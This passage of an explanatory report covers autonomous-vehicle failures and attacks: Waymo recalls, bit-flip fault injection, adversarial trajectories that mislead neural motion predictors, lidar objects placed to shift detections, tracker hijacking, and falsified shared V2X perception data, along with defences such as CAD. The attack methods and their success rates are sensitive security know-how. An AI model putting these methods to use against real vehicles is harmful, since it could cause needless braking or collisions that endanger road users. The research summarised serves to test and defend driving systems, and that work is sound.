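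The causes were more mixed when Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones that spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April passed signs for closed ramps and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to The Washington Times (2026), Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said that it accelerated to about 70 mph in the construction lane and that no one answered his calls for help.

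Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area events to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second would be a planning error, in which the penalty for entering a closed lane was too low compared with that for staying near another danger. For the Phoenix events, Waymo reports only that the cars did not recognise the closures. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The new software improved recognition of construction zones and corrected the priorities. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

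The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed a new recall, which according to Rivers covers 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles. The June update had not solved the problem, unless all eleven incidents involved sixth-generation cars, which the June recall did not cover. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy.

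Waymo filed a second recall the same day, for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. NHTSA says a car may stop for a hand signal but fail to remain stopped, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). This recall also covers 4,488 vehicles, and Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

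It is unclear from these accounts which stage of the software caused the error. The Waymo car may have dropped an instruction too soon when the officer disappeared from view, whereas in the Cruise crash the software relied too long on a forecast about something it could no longer see. A rule that kept all hidden information for longer, or for less time, would fix one case and worsen the other. The software has to distinguish an instruction, which remains valid until someone changes it, from a forecast of movement, which becomes less reliable over time.

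NHTSA is also investigating a collision on 23 January 2026 near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and was struck by a Waymo car. Waymo said the child had minor injuries. It is too early to call this a prediction failure. A car can't track someone it can't see, although it can slow down where children are likely to appear.

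### How a flipped bit can alter a plan

Hardware faults can corrupt a plan even when the software is correct. A particle of radiation, an unstable power supply or an ageing component can flip one of the bits, each a 0 or a 1, that a computer uses to store numbers. The effect depends on which bit flips. Many programs store a distance as a 32-bit floating-point number, where a flip can change the sign (one bit), the exponent, which sets the scale (eight bits), or the fraction, which sets the exact value within that scale (23 bits).

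Take the stationary van 25 metres ahead of the ego vehicle in the earlier braking example. In this format, 25 is 1.5625 × 2⁴. Flipping a single bit would change the stored distance as follows:

| Flipped bit | Stored distance |
|---|---|
| None | 25 m |
| Last bit of the fraction | 25.000002 m |
| Eighth bit of the fraction | 25.06 m |
| First bit of the fraction | 17 m |
| Last bit of the exponent | 12.5 m |
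| Third-last bit of the exponent | 400 m |
| First bit of the exponent | almost 0 m |

Flipping any one of the last 16 of the 32 bits, all of which belong to the fraction, would change the van's recorded distance by less than seven centimetres, and the planner would almost certainly choose the same trajectory. A flip that changed the distance to 400 metres would make the van seem irrelevant, and one that changed it to almost zero could trigger emergency braking. A simple plausibility check can reject a sudden jump to 400 metres. A change from 25 metres to 17 is harder to catch because a van could plausibly be that close.

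Even a large error may do no harm if it is brief. If a planner that updates ten times a second receives a wrong distance of 400 metres to a van ahead for one cycle, the next measurement replaces it and the car still stops before reaching the van.

Engineers call a fault masked when it doesn't affect the result. The program may overwrite a flipped bit before reading it, or never read it at all. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit in a stored number, though it doesn't protect every calculation inside the processor. The tracker may smooth out a wrong position. A fault can also be too small to change the planner's decision. If the planner assigns a penalty of 5 to passing the van and 10 to braking, it still chooses to pass when a fault raises the first penalty to 6.

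Errors in stored parameters are a greater concern because the car reuses the parameters in every cycle. Most weights in a neural network are small, and flipping the first exponent bit of a weight smaller than 2 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network may then produce nonsense for every scene until the computer reloads the weight. Replanning does not help because each new plan relies on the same damaged network.

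Engineers use fault injection to test a system, deliberately corrupting a value and observing what the car does. Choosing faults at random is inefficient because masking prevents most of them from having a dangerous effect. This is why the 5,000 random faults that Jha and colleagues injected in 2019 revealed little. They developed Bayesian fault injection to look for the dangerous ones.

Their method uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how some variables affect the probabilities of others. The network links the outputs of the driving software's stages to one another and to the car's movement over successive moments. The researchers could use it to estimate how a fault would have changed a recorded scene, for example how much of the safety margin would have remained if the throttle command had been at its maximum at a given moment. The method selected a fault if the car had been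 safe in the original scene but the model predicted that the fault would use up the whole margin. The researchers then ran these faults in the full simulator to check whether they were actually dangerous.

The search took less than four hours, and 82 per cent of the faults it selected proved dangerous in the simulator. Those faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes, so a fault at a random moment would fall in one of those scenes less than 1 per cent of the time. To be dangerous, it would also have to corrupt the right variable by a large enough amount.

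The 82 per cent figure does not measure how many dangerous faults the model missed or how likely a hardware fault is to cause a crash. The researchers chose harmful values for the software's variables, and a real flipped bit may rarely produce those values at the critical moment. The method is more useful for finding scenes where a car has little room for error, so that engineers can test their safeguards there first.

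## Misleading the forecast by the way another car is driven

A driver in Las Vegas unintentionally misled a Zoox robotaxi by creeping out of a driveway and then stopping. An attacker could cause the same kind of error on purpose. The attacker's car stays in its lane at an ordinary speed, but it weaves slightly or varies its speed in a pattern that makes the ego vehicle forecast a lane change or a stop that never happens. Researchers call such a path an adversarial trajectory. The attacker doesn't need to break into the ego vehicle or interfere with its sensors, which measure the other car's positions correctly.

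### How the attacker chooses a path

A small sideways movement can be enough to mislead a forecast. Suppose a very simple predictor extends a line through a van's last two positions, taken half a second apart. While the van drives along the middle of its lane, the forecast keeps it there. If the last position is 0.3 metres further left, the predictor calculates a sideways speed of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 m/s and forecasts a further 1.8 metres of drift over the next three seconds. The forecast then ends 2.1 metres from the middle of the lane, which is past the edge of a 3.7-metre lane. The van therefore appears to be moving into the next lane, although its driver has already straightened up.

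Neural predictors use more positions and often a map, so an attacker can't work out the best movement by hand. Zhang and colleagues used optimisation to search for the most damaging small shifts to the past positions in a recorded trajectory.

They measured the error in six ways. Two were ADE and FDE, which rise whichever way the forecast goes wrong. An attacker who wants the ego vehicle to brake for a false lane change needs an error in one particular direction, so the other four measures cover errors to the left, right, front and rear:

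directional error = (1/n) × [(ŷ₁ − y₁) · r₁ + (ŷ₂ − y₂) · r₂ + … + (ŷₙ − yₙ) · rₙ]

Here ŷ is a forecast position and y is the actual position. Each r is an arrow of length one in the chosen direction, such as left of the van's direction of travel. Multiplying by r keeps only the part of the error in that direction, and errors the opposite way count as negative. If the van continues straight from its new position, the errors at half-second steps are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 metres, and their average, the directional error, is 1.05 metres. If it returns to the middle of its lane at once, each error is 0.3 metres larger and the average is 1.35 metres.

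Without limits, the search would make the van drive wildly. For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of speed, of acceleration along and across the road, and of the rate at which acceleration changes. They allowed values up to three standard deviations from the mean and moved no position by more than one metre. If a candidate path broke a limit, they scaled down all its shifts by the same factor until it complied. The limits differed greatly between datasets, with acceleration along the road capped at 2.6 m/s² in nuScenes but 9.9 m/s² in Apolloscape, a set of recordings from city streets. The Apolloscape limit would permit an emergency stop, so a path within the limits could still include hard braking.

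The white-box search was projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient of the error. The black-box search, particle swarm optimisation, needs only the model's forecasts. It keeps ten candidate sets of shifts, called particles, and runs the predictor on each. Each particle then moves towards a mixture of its own best solution so far and the best found by any particle, while keeping some of its previous motion. This repeats for up to 100 rounds. The two searches raised the error by similar amounts, probably because there are only a few positions to adjust and the limits are tight. The gradient search used smaller shifts.

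### The 2022 results

Zhang and colleagues attacked three predictors (FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++) in 100 scenes from each of three datasets (Apolloscape, nuScenes and NGSIM). When the attacker had to mislead only one forecast, average displacement error (ADE) rose by an average of 167 per cent and final displacement error (FDE) by 150 per cent. In 62.2 per cent of attacks, the average directional error exceeded half a lane width. These were the first such measurements. Later researchers showed that some of the attacker's paths were undrivable.

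The attack was much weaker when it had to mislead consecutive forecasts rather than a single one. On Apolloscape, it raised ADE by 239 per cent for a single forecast and by 142 per cent over three seconds of consecutive forecasts. The average sideways error fell from 2.49 metres to 0.95, and the share of errors above half a lane width fell from 53.6 per cent to 22 per cent. Consecutive forecasts use many of the same past positions, so the attacker has to choose shifts in those positions that work reasonably well for every forecast. The figures for sustained attacks matter more for safety, since a car that replans several times a second can often recover from one bad forecast.

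Movements limited to 0.2 metres instead of one metre still raised ADE on Apolloscape by 86 per cent, and 27 per cent of the errors exceeded half a lane width.

Without an attack, Trajectron++ had the lowest error on all three datasets, but under attack FQA did better on Apolloscape and NGSIM. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so shifts to earlier ones hardly affect it. Adding a map to Trajectron++ reduced its average displacement error by 22 per cent without an attack and by 31 per cent under attack. The map helps under attack because the attacker can't alter it by driving differently.

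Zhang and colleagues also worked out how some of these errors would affect a plan. In one scene, a car drove alongside the ego vehicle. Shifts of at most half a metre in that car's position, sustained for three seconds, raised the forecast's average leftward error from 0.18 metres to 1.27, and the forecast crossed the ego vehicle's path. Under the planning logic in Baidu's Apollo software, the ego vehicle would try to stop behind the crossing point, which would require braking at 12 m/s². Few cars can brake that hard even on a dry road, so in practice the ego vehicle would make an emergency stop.

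In another scene, the attack hid a real lane change. The ego vehicle would have recognised it 2.5 seconds late, travelling 37.5 metres in that time at 15 m/s. In a third scene, a car about ten metres ahead kept to its lane but varied its speed. One of the forecasts became half as long, as if the car were about to brake, and the planner slowed the ego vehicle.

### Paths that a real car can drive

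The toy example shows that two positions a second are too few to show how hard a car has to turn or brake between them, so an impossible manoeuvre can go unnoticed. The van's calculated sideways speed rises from zero to 0.6 m/s in half a second. The calculated acceleration is therefore 1.2 m/s², within Zhang and colleagues' limit of 1.9 m/s² for Apolloscape. But if the van is travelling straight ahead when it reaches the first position, it must accelerate sideways at 2.4 m/s² or more to move 0.3 metres in the next half second.

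Cao and colleagues dealt with this problem in *AdvDO* by filling in the missing positions and then adjusting the car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions. They used a kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies a car to one front wheel and one rear wheel. Given a speed v, a heading θ, an acceleration a and a path curvature κ, it calculates the state after a short time Δt:

new speed = v + a × Δt

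new heading = θ + v × κ × Δt

The position then changes according to the speed and heading. The search keeps a and κ within a real car's limits, so a car can drive the resulting path. Other terms in the objective keep the path close to the original and away from other vehicles.

Cao and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ and another predictor, AgentFormer, in 150 nuScenes scenes. These are the results for AgentFormer with a map:

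| Attack | ADE | FDE | Paths that turn too sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 3.81 m | 0% |
| 2022 method | 2.34 m | 4.78 m | 10% |
| 2022 method with a real car's limits | 1.88 m | 3.89 m | 0% |
| *AdvDO*, final position and speed unchanged | 2.23 m | 4.54 m | 0% |
| *AdvDO*, initial position and speed unchanged | 3.39 m | 5.75 m | 0% |

The 2022 method had almost no effect when limited to paths a real car could drive, because its search was bad at finding damaging ones. The predictor was still vulnerable, and *AdvDO* found far more damaging paths that also respected a car's limits. *AdvDO* lost about three-quarters of its effect on ADE when the car had to finish the observed period at its original position and speed. The simple predictor in the toy example has the same weakness, since its forecast depends heavily on the latest movement.

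Fixed limits don't suit every speed, because a swerve that looks normal in slow traffic can be violent on a motorway. In *SA-Attack*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) also objected that *AdvDO*'s paths drift away from the original path and may not join up smoothly with what the car does next.

The method has two stages. It first searches for a path that misleads the predictor, moving each position by at most a metre but without checking whether a car could drive the path. It then simulates a driver following that path. The simulated driver turns the wheel gradually and steers towards a point ahead, which is further away at higher speeds. At high speed, this smooths out small wiggles. The path ends at the car's real next position, so there is no sudden jump.

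Yin and colleagues tested the attack on Trajectron++ and GRIP++, using 100 scenes each from nuScenes and Apolloscape. The attack raised ADE by 120 per cent and FDE by 82 per cent on average. None of its paths needed an acceleration above 1.8 m/s², while about 10 per cent of the paths from the 2022 method needed more than 6 m/s². Even when Trajectron++ used a map, the attack raised its ADE from 1.99 metres to 5.34 metres.

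### Forecasts that turn out to be right

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection to earlier attacks. Most of them change a car's past movements but compare the forecast with what the car did next in the original recording. Suppose an attacker wants to turn left at a junction while the ego vehicle forecasts that the attacker's car will go straight. The altered approach may leave the attacker's car moving too fast, or at the wrong angle, to make the turn. If it has to go straight, the forecast was correct and the attack has failed, even though the calculated error is large because the recorded car turned left.

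Their method therefore adjusts acceleration and curvature throughout the observed approach and the later motion. It keeps both close to the original, so the attacker can still complete the intended manoeuvre. They tested it on Trajectron++ with L-GAP, a dataset in which 16 people in a driving simulator turned left across the path of an oncoming car. The model forecast 1.2 seconds ahead.

| What the attack changes | ADE |
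|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m |
| Past positions | 4.05 m |
| Past acceleration and curvature | 1.03 m |
| Past and later acceleration and curvature, with both paths kept close to the original | 0.25 m |

Most of the error disappeared as the attack became more realistic. The attack on positions needed an average acceleration of 53 m/s², more than five times the acceleration due to gravity. This figure is so high partly because L-GAP records ten positions a second. At that rate, moving a single position by ten centimetres implies an acceleration of 20 m/s². At two positions a second, the same shift implies only 0.8 m/s².

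The figure of 0.25 metres probably understates the danger. When the researchers searched for the largest FDE instead of the largest ADE, under the same constraints, they found an attack with an ADE of 0.58 metres. The search for the largest ADE had therefore missed a stronger attack.

Later results varied much more. In 2026, several of the same researchers applied the method to two predictors and two datasets. L-GAP was one, and the other was rounD, which contains drone recordings of German roundabouts. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, report these average errors for the undefended models:

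| Predictor and dataset | ADE without attack | Limit of 0.25 m | Limit of 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.47 m | 0.66 m | 2.06 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.17 m | 1.87 m | 2.95 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.12 m | 4.99 m | 6.34 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.54 m | 0.66 m | 0.75 m |

On rounD, an attack with a limit of one metre multiplied the error of Trajectron++ by more than 50 but raised that of ADAPT by only 39 per cent. Before the attack, Trajectron++ was much more accurate than ADAPT. Averaging vulnerability across predictors would hide these differences, so developers need to test the model they use.

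The 2025 experiments also included an attack that hides a coming collision. In 72 per cent of cases, the attacker's car was on course to hit the ego vehicle while the model almost always forecast that it would miss. The researchers consider this more dangerous than causing needless braking, because the ego vehicle may have no time to react. The attack shifted the car's past path by at most about seven centimetres but did not keep its later path close to the original. In effect, the car approached normally and turned into the ego vehicle during the last 1.2 seconds. A human driver might not have foreseen that either, so the result is weak evidence of a flaw specific to Trajectron++.

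### Searching with less information

Some attackers may want the ego vehicle to forecast one particular path. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (Tan, Wang and Kantaros, 2023) presents an attack whose search brings the forecast as close as possible to a path the attacker has chosen. *EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) has a looser goal, which is to steer the forecast towards the space just ahead of the ego vehicle.

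They also changed the search so that it adjusts a compressed form of the trajectory. A neural network reduces the trajectory to a small set of numbers in a "latent space". One number represents timing, three represent whether the car is going straight, left or right, and others cover the remaining features. After the attack alters these numbers, a second network turns them back into a path. Training on recorded traffic from the Argoverse dataset makes the path resemble ordinary driving.

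In 250 tests, the attack succeeded in 89.2 per cent of cases against the predictor VectorNet and 87.6 per cent against another, TNT. *SA-Attack* succeeded in 85.2 and 72.4 per cent, respectively. Against Traj-LLM, a predictor from the same research group that incorporates a language model, the success rate was 41.6 per cent.

The paper's comparison with older attacks calls for caution. The paper takes its success criterion from earlier work without restating it. Three of its four pairs of ADE and FDE values for the two oldest attacks also match, to the centimetre, values that Cao and colleagues reported for different predictors on a different dataset. New experiments are unlikely to have produced the same numbers.

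*DTP-Attack* (2026) needs the least information of these methods. Its search uses only a yes-or-no answer to whether a path has misled the forecast by a set amount, such as two metres sideways or three metres along the road. It starts with a large random change to the original path that gets a yes. It then repeatedly takes a random step that keeps roughly the same distance from the original path, followed by a step towards that path, and keeps each step only if the answer is still yes. The final path is close to the original and only just succeeds. In one example, the average change fell from 9.48 metres to 1.20 after 24 queries and 0.29 after about 2,000.

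The main tests allowed 1,000 queries per scene. The success rate was between 76 and 81 per cent for GRIP++ and Trajectron++ without a map, on nuScenes and Apolloscape, but 41 per cent for Trajectron++ with a map. When the goal was a large error in any direction, ADE rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value. The average change to the path was between 0.12 and 0.45 metres.

Nobody could repeat a scene 1,000 times in traffic, so even this attacker would need a copy of the software or a substitute model to query.

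### Transfer between prediction models

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer on Apolloscape by computing paths for one predictor and feeding them to another. About 90 per cent of the transferred paths raised the error, but often not by much. The table shows the error on the new target as a percentage of the error on the predictor for which the attack was designed:

| New target | Attack designed for FQA | Attack designed for GRIP++ | Attack designed for Trajectron++ |
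|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | – | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | – | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | – |

These percentages make transfer look more effective than it was, because they include the error each target would have made anyway. The 16 per cent for Trajectron++ may represent very little added error.

Cao and colleagues used a better measure, which compares only the increase in error. At least 77 per cent of the increase carried over between versions of the same predictor with and without a map. Attacks also transferred between AgentFormer and Trajectron++, though less reliably. Bai and colleagues trained their attack using VectorNet, so its success against TNT suggests that transfer can sometimes be strong. All these tests used published research models. An attacker who knows which open-source predictor a company has adapted would have a large advantage over one who has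 to guess.

### Carrying out the attack on the road

The attacker has to get close to the ego vehicle, compute a path for the next few seconds, and drive it accurately enough for the attack to work. Few people could steer to within 20 centimetres of a computed line while matching its timing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could drive the attacking car, which is plausible, but none of these experiments used a real attacking car on a road. The ego vehicle's tracker would also smooth and slightly misplace the attacker's movements before the predictor received them. *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) reports success rates above 87 per cent on two predictors and two datasets, and found that its attack still worked with noise from the stages before prediction.

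A predictor uses the movements of all nearby road users, so the attacker may also have to anticipate other traffic. In most experiments, the attacker knows in advance how everyone else will move. Zhang and colleagues instead had the attacker forecast the other vehicles with GRIP++ in 75 Apolloscape scenes, and the attack kept 95 per cent of its effect. In a separate test, removing half or all of the other traffic made no apparent difference to the error under attack. The forecast for the attacker's car depends largely on that car's own movements, so imperfect knowledge of other traffic seems to be a minor obstacle.

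Whether these attacks would go undetected is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues found that the paths they generated changed acceleration unusually often, which could reveal the attack, although some ordinary drivers do the same. Later attacks are smoother. Cao and colleagues showed 50 of their paths to five licensed drivers, who on average judged that only 2.2 of them broke traffic rules. This suggests that other motorists might not notice an attack, although software that compares accelerations over several seconds might detect it.

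An adversarial trajectory is easier to deny than cutting in front of a self-driving car, which anyone can do to make it brake. The attacker never leaves the lane, and the ego vehicle appears to have braked for no reason. Research on these attacks is also useful even if there is no real attacker. Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as a way to discover the worst forecasts that realistic driving can cause. Cao and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of the model because a secure system should not depend on keeping its design secret. Both are good reasons to run the tests, but they don't show that such attacks are likely.

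There is less evidence that these attacks cause crashes than that they mislead forecasts. *SA-Attack*, *DTP-Attack* and the two studies by Schumann and colleagues report only open-loop results. Zhang and colleagues ran Apollo 6.0 in a driving simulator and made it brake for a false lane change, but they describe only one such scene. *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* also reports hard braking in a production-grade simulator.

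Bai and colleagues came closest to a road test, using a real vehicle running Autoware with the TNT predictor and simulating the attacking cars around it. On a straight road, the forecast resembled a U-turn and the vehicle made an emergency stop. On a curve, the vehicle broke traffic rules and then became stuck. They tried four kinds of road but don't report how many runs they made or how many succeeded.

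Only Cao and colleagues counted collisions over a large set of scenes. In closed-loop tests on 150 scenes, they counted 12 collisions with one planner and 7 with the other. They don't report how often the same planners crashed in those scenes without the attack, so it is unclear how many of the collisions the attack caused.

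## False objects and false messages

An attacker needs a moving car and very accurate steering to follow an adversarial trajectory. Neither is necessary if the attacker can make the ego vehicle misjudge another car's position, because even a parked car can then appear to pull out. The false position can come from the ego vehicle's own sensors or from data that other vehicles send it.

### How a shifted detection becomes a false forecast

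A tracker calculates an object's velocity from successive detections, so unstable detections produce unstable tracks, as *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) points out. Suppose a van is parked 1.5 metres to the side of the ego vehicle's path, and a detector running ten times a second places it 0.2 metres too close to the path in one frame and 0.4 metres too close in the next. The apparent movement of 0.2 metres in 0.1 seconds gives a sideways speed of 2 m/s, which would bring the van into the path in about half a second.

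Real trackers smooth their estimates. The example tracker in the table moves its position estimate halfway to each new detection and changes its speed estimate by 1 m/s for every metre between the detected and expected positions. Positive numbers mean towards the ego vehicle's path.

| Time | Detected shift | Expected shift | Estimated shift | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.20 m | 0 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s |
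| 0.2 s | 0.40 m | 0.12 m | 0.26 m | 0.48 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 0 m | 0.31 m | 0.15 m | 0.17 m/s |
| 0.4 s | 0 m | 0.17 m | 0.09 m | 0.00 m/s |

At 0.2 seconds, smoothing has cut the false speed from 2 m/s to 0.48 m/s. A constant-velocity forecast made then still has the van moving 0.26 + 3 × 0.48 = 1.7 metres within three seconds, into the ego vehicle's path. Two correct detections then remove the false speed.

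Heading errors have a similar effect. If the tracker estimates that the van is moving forward at 1 m/s and the detector reports its heading as 30 degrees too far towards the road, the van appears to move sideways at 0.5 m/s.

### Tracker hijacking

The tracker in the example recovers because it matches the correct detections to the van's existing track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) described an attack on camera-based tracking that prevents this recovery. An adversarial patch on a car makes the detector report a box beside the car's real position, for as little as one frame. The tracker matches that box to the car's track and gives the track a false velocity. By the next frame, the track may have moved so far that the correct box no longer matches it.

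Two ordinary safeguards then prolong the error. A tracker keeps an unmatched track for a set number of frames in case the detector has briefly missed the object. It also waits for several detections before starting a new track, in case the first ones were false. If these limits are 20 frames and 5 frames, at ten frames a second, the false track lasts two seconds and the real car has no track for half a second. In the earlier example of the stationary van, braking half a second late turned a safe stop into a collision at 3.9 m/s.

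Attacking one frame is not always enough, because if the false track is still close to the car, the tracker matches the two again and the error disappears.

A brief misclassification can also break an object's track. In one test in *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, the error left a car with too little motion history, so the predictor made no forecast for it. *SoK* notes that this result depends on the design of the tracker and predictor. The Uber software in Tempe lost a pedestrian's history in much the same way, though no attacker was involved.

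### Objects placed near a parked car

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses detection errors to disrupt trajectory prediction. The researchers placed ordinary objects near a parked car. The lidar points from these objects changed the car's apparent shape, so the detector put its bounding box in slightly the wrong place or at the wrong angle. Most position errors were under a metre, but the detected heading sometimes flipped to nearly the opposite direction.

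The predictors Lou and colleagues tested use five past states, and the latest one affects the forecast most. Without an attack, Trajectron++'s forecast for the parked car was on average 6.3 metres from the ego vehicle's planned path. Altering only the oldest state reduced that distance to 6.1 metres, while altering only the latest reduced it to 2.7 metres. They therefore designed the attack for a single point on the road. They searched for an error at that point that would send the forecast into the ego vehicle's path at a range of speeds, then for object positions that would cause roughly that error. The search requires full knowledge of the detector, tracker and predictor.

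In 100 nuScenes scenes, the attack made the parked car's forecast path cross the ego vehicle's planned path in 63 per cent of cases. This share is called the "collision rate", although no cars collided. With a much shorter search, the attack changed more than half of 400 plans to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. Object positions computed for Trajectron++ gave a collision rate of up to 31 per cent when used against AgentFormer.

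The researchers also drove a test car past a parked Tesla at 5 and 10 km/h. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 passes, where success meant shifting the planned path by more than a metre on average. None of the ten passes with objects at random positions succeeded. Placing objects ten centimetres from their computed positions reduced the success rate to three in five, and placing them 30 centimetres away reduced it to one in five. Because the team recorded the sensor data and ran the driving software on it afterwards, the trials show that real lidar data can make a planner choose to brake, but not what would happen to a car in traffic.

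The effect fades once the ego vehicle passes the chosen point, because the false state is no longer the latest one. Yu, Han and colleagues, in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, extended the attack over several frames. They computed a harmful error for each of five consecutive forecasts and searched for object positions that would produce the whole sequence. The search treats each object as a single point, which makes the result less dependent on the object's size and angle. These are their results for 50 nuScenes scenes:

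| Measure | No attack | 2024 attack | Multi-frame attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between forecast and ego vehicle's plan | 8.9 m | 7.2 m | 6.4 m |
| Average change in the ego vehicle's plan | 0 m | 1.2 m | 2.4 m |
| Collision rate at the chosen point | 0% | 42% | 64% |
| Collision rate averaged over four time steps | – | 26% | 53% |

The last row is the best evidence that the effect lasts longer. The 64 per cent figure is less reliable, because the rate varied between 44 and 68 per cent when the researchers changed one setting of their search. Against AgentFormer, the new attack had a collision rate of 26 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the older one.

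Yu, Han and colleagues also found that the 2024 attack stopped working when the ego vehicle was only ten centimetres from the expected point, while their own attack lost less than a quarter of its strength at distances of up to a metre. Lou and colleagues had found the 2024 attack more tolerant of such offsets in their road trials, where two or three passes in five succeeded with the test car a metre to one side. The multi-frame attack has had no road trial.

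Camera-based systems can make similar errors. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on a car that shifts the car's apparent position as the viewing angle changes. In one scene, the shift grew from 0.42 to 0.77 to 1.16 metres over three frames. The patterned car appeared to drift towards the self-driving car, which aborted its overtaking manoeuvre.

The flipped headings offer one way to detect the lidar attack. In a time Δt, a car with speed v, wheelbase L and maximum steering angle θ can turn by at most:

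largest heading change = v × Δt × tan θ / L

Lou and colleagues use a wheelbase of 2.5 metres and a generous steering limit of 57 degrees, so a car moving at 1 m/s can turn by at most about 18 degrees in half a second. A larger change must be a detection error. Their check flagged 44.5 per cent of 400 attacked scenes, and replacing the impossible states cut the collision rate from 40 to 25 per cent. Running the detector five times with random parts of the network switched off cut the rate to 18 per cent but took considerably more computing time. PercepGuard, an existing check on whether an object moves as its class should, flagged only four of the 400 scenes.

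### Data shared between vehicles

Cars can use V2X to share what their sensors detect, so one car can learn about a cyclist hidden behind a lorry from another car with a clear view. Engineers call this collaborative perception. The cars may exchange raw lidar points, bounding boxes around detected objects, or feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a detection network computes from the points before it produces boxes. Most research systems use feature maps, which need less bandwidth than raw points and preserve more information than boxes.

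*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) showed that one dishonest participant could add false vehicles to another car's view or remove real ones. The attacks succeeded in at least 86 per cent of simulated cases when cars shared lidar points or feature maps. When cars shared bounding boxes of detected objects, adding a vehicle was trivial, but removing one worked in only 0.3 per cent of cases because honest cars still reported it.

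They also tested the attacks on recordings from three real cars at MCity, a test site built like a small town. In one scene, a false vehicle appeared in 76 per cent of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. In another, the attack hid a vehicle approaching from behind while the ego vehicle merged, and Apollo reported a collision.

Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD) is a defence in which each car shares a map of the space around it, marked as free, occupied or unknown. CAD raises an alarm if the combined data show a vehicle where an honest car has marked free space, or if an occupied area has no detected vehicle. Its developers report that it detects 91.5 per cent of attacks with about 3 per cent false alarms, although their results for individual attacks in simulation are between 81 and 84 per cent. False alarms are about 12 percentage points more common for pedestrians,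 whose small outlines are harder to compare.

CAD can't detect a false object in a place that no honest car can observe. Such places are rare near the ego vehicle, since honest cars' maps covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of it in the simulated scenes.

### Shifts below the detection threshold

CAD ignores small disagreements between maps, because honest cars' measurements never match perfectly. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents an attack that stays within this tolerance. The attacker shifts the reported position of a real vehicle by at most half a metre per frame, rather than inventing a vehicle. The false box overlaps most of the space the vehicle occupies, so little of it falls on ground that other cars have marked as free.

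The attacker controls one participating car and knows the perception model, but not the ego vehicle's tracker, predictor or planner. In single-frame tests with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, the detected box moved close to the attacker's chosen position in 75 to 94 per cent of simulated cases and 76 per cent of cases from real recordings. The main experiment limited each shift to 0.5 metres and ran for three frames. The tracker accumulated an error of about 1.4 metres, which led to an average displacement error (ADE) of roughly three to five metres in the predictor's output.

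Zhang, Zhang and Mao counted a case as dangerous if the forecast put the shifted vehicle within three metres of the ego vehicle, close enough to trigger emergency braking in typical driving software. This happened in 19 to 50 per cent of simulated scenes, depending on the perception model and what the attacker knew. On real recordings the figure was 7 to 11 per cent, or three to five scenes out of about 45.

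They then ran a complete driving system in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. In 9 of 12 runs, the ego vehicle braked on a clear road because a car in the next lane seemed to be moving into its lane. It slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h within a second, a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s², which would often give an attentive driver behind it enough time to stop. The opposite attack made a stopped vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane seem to be outside it. This delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs, and time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. In the worst run it fell to 0.1 seconds, at 22 km/h.

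The table shows the share of three-frame attacks that each defence detected when the researchers set it to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of normal cases. LUCIA and MADE are earlier defences, and PoseGuard is the researchers' own.

| Defence | What it examines | Simulated scenes | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Free and occupied space | 5.0–13.1% | 5.5–6.5% |
| LUCIA | Whole feature maps | 4.8–8.5% | 4.4% |
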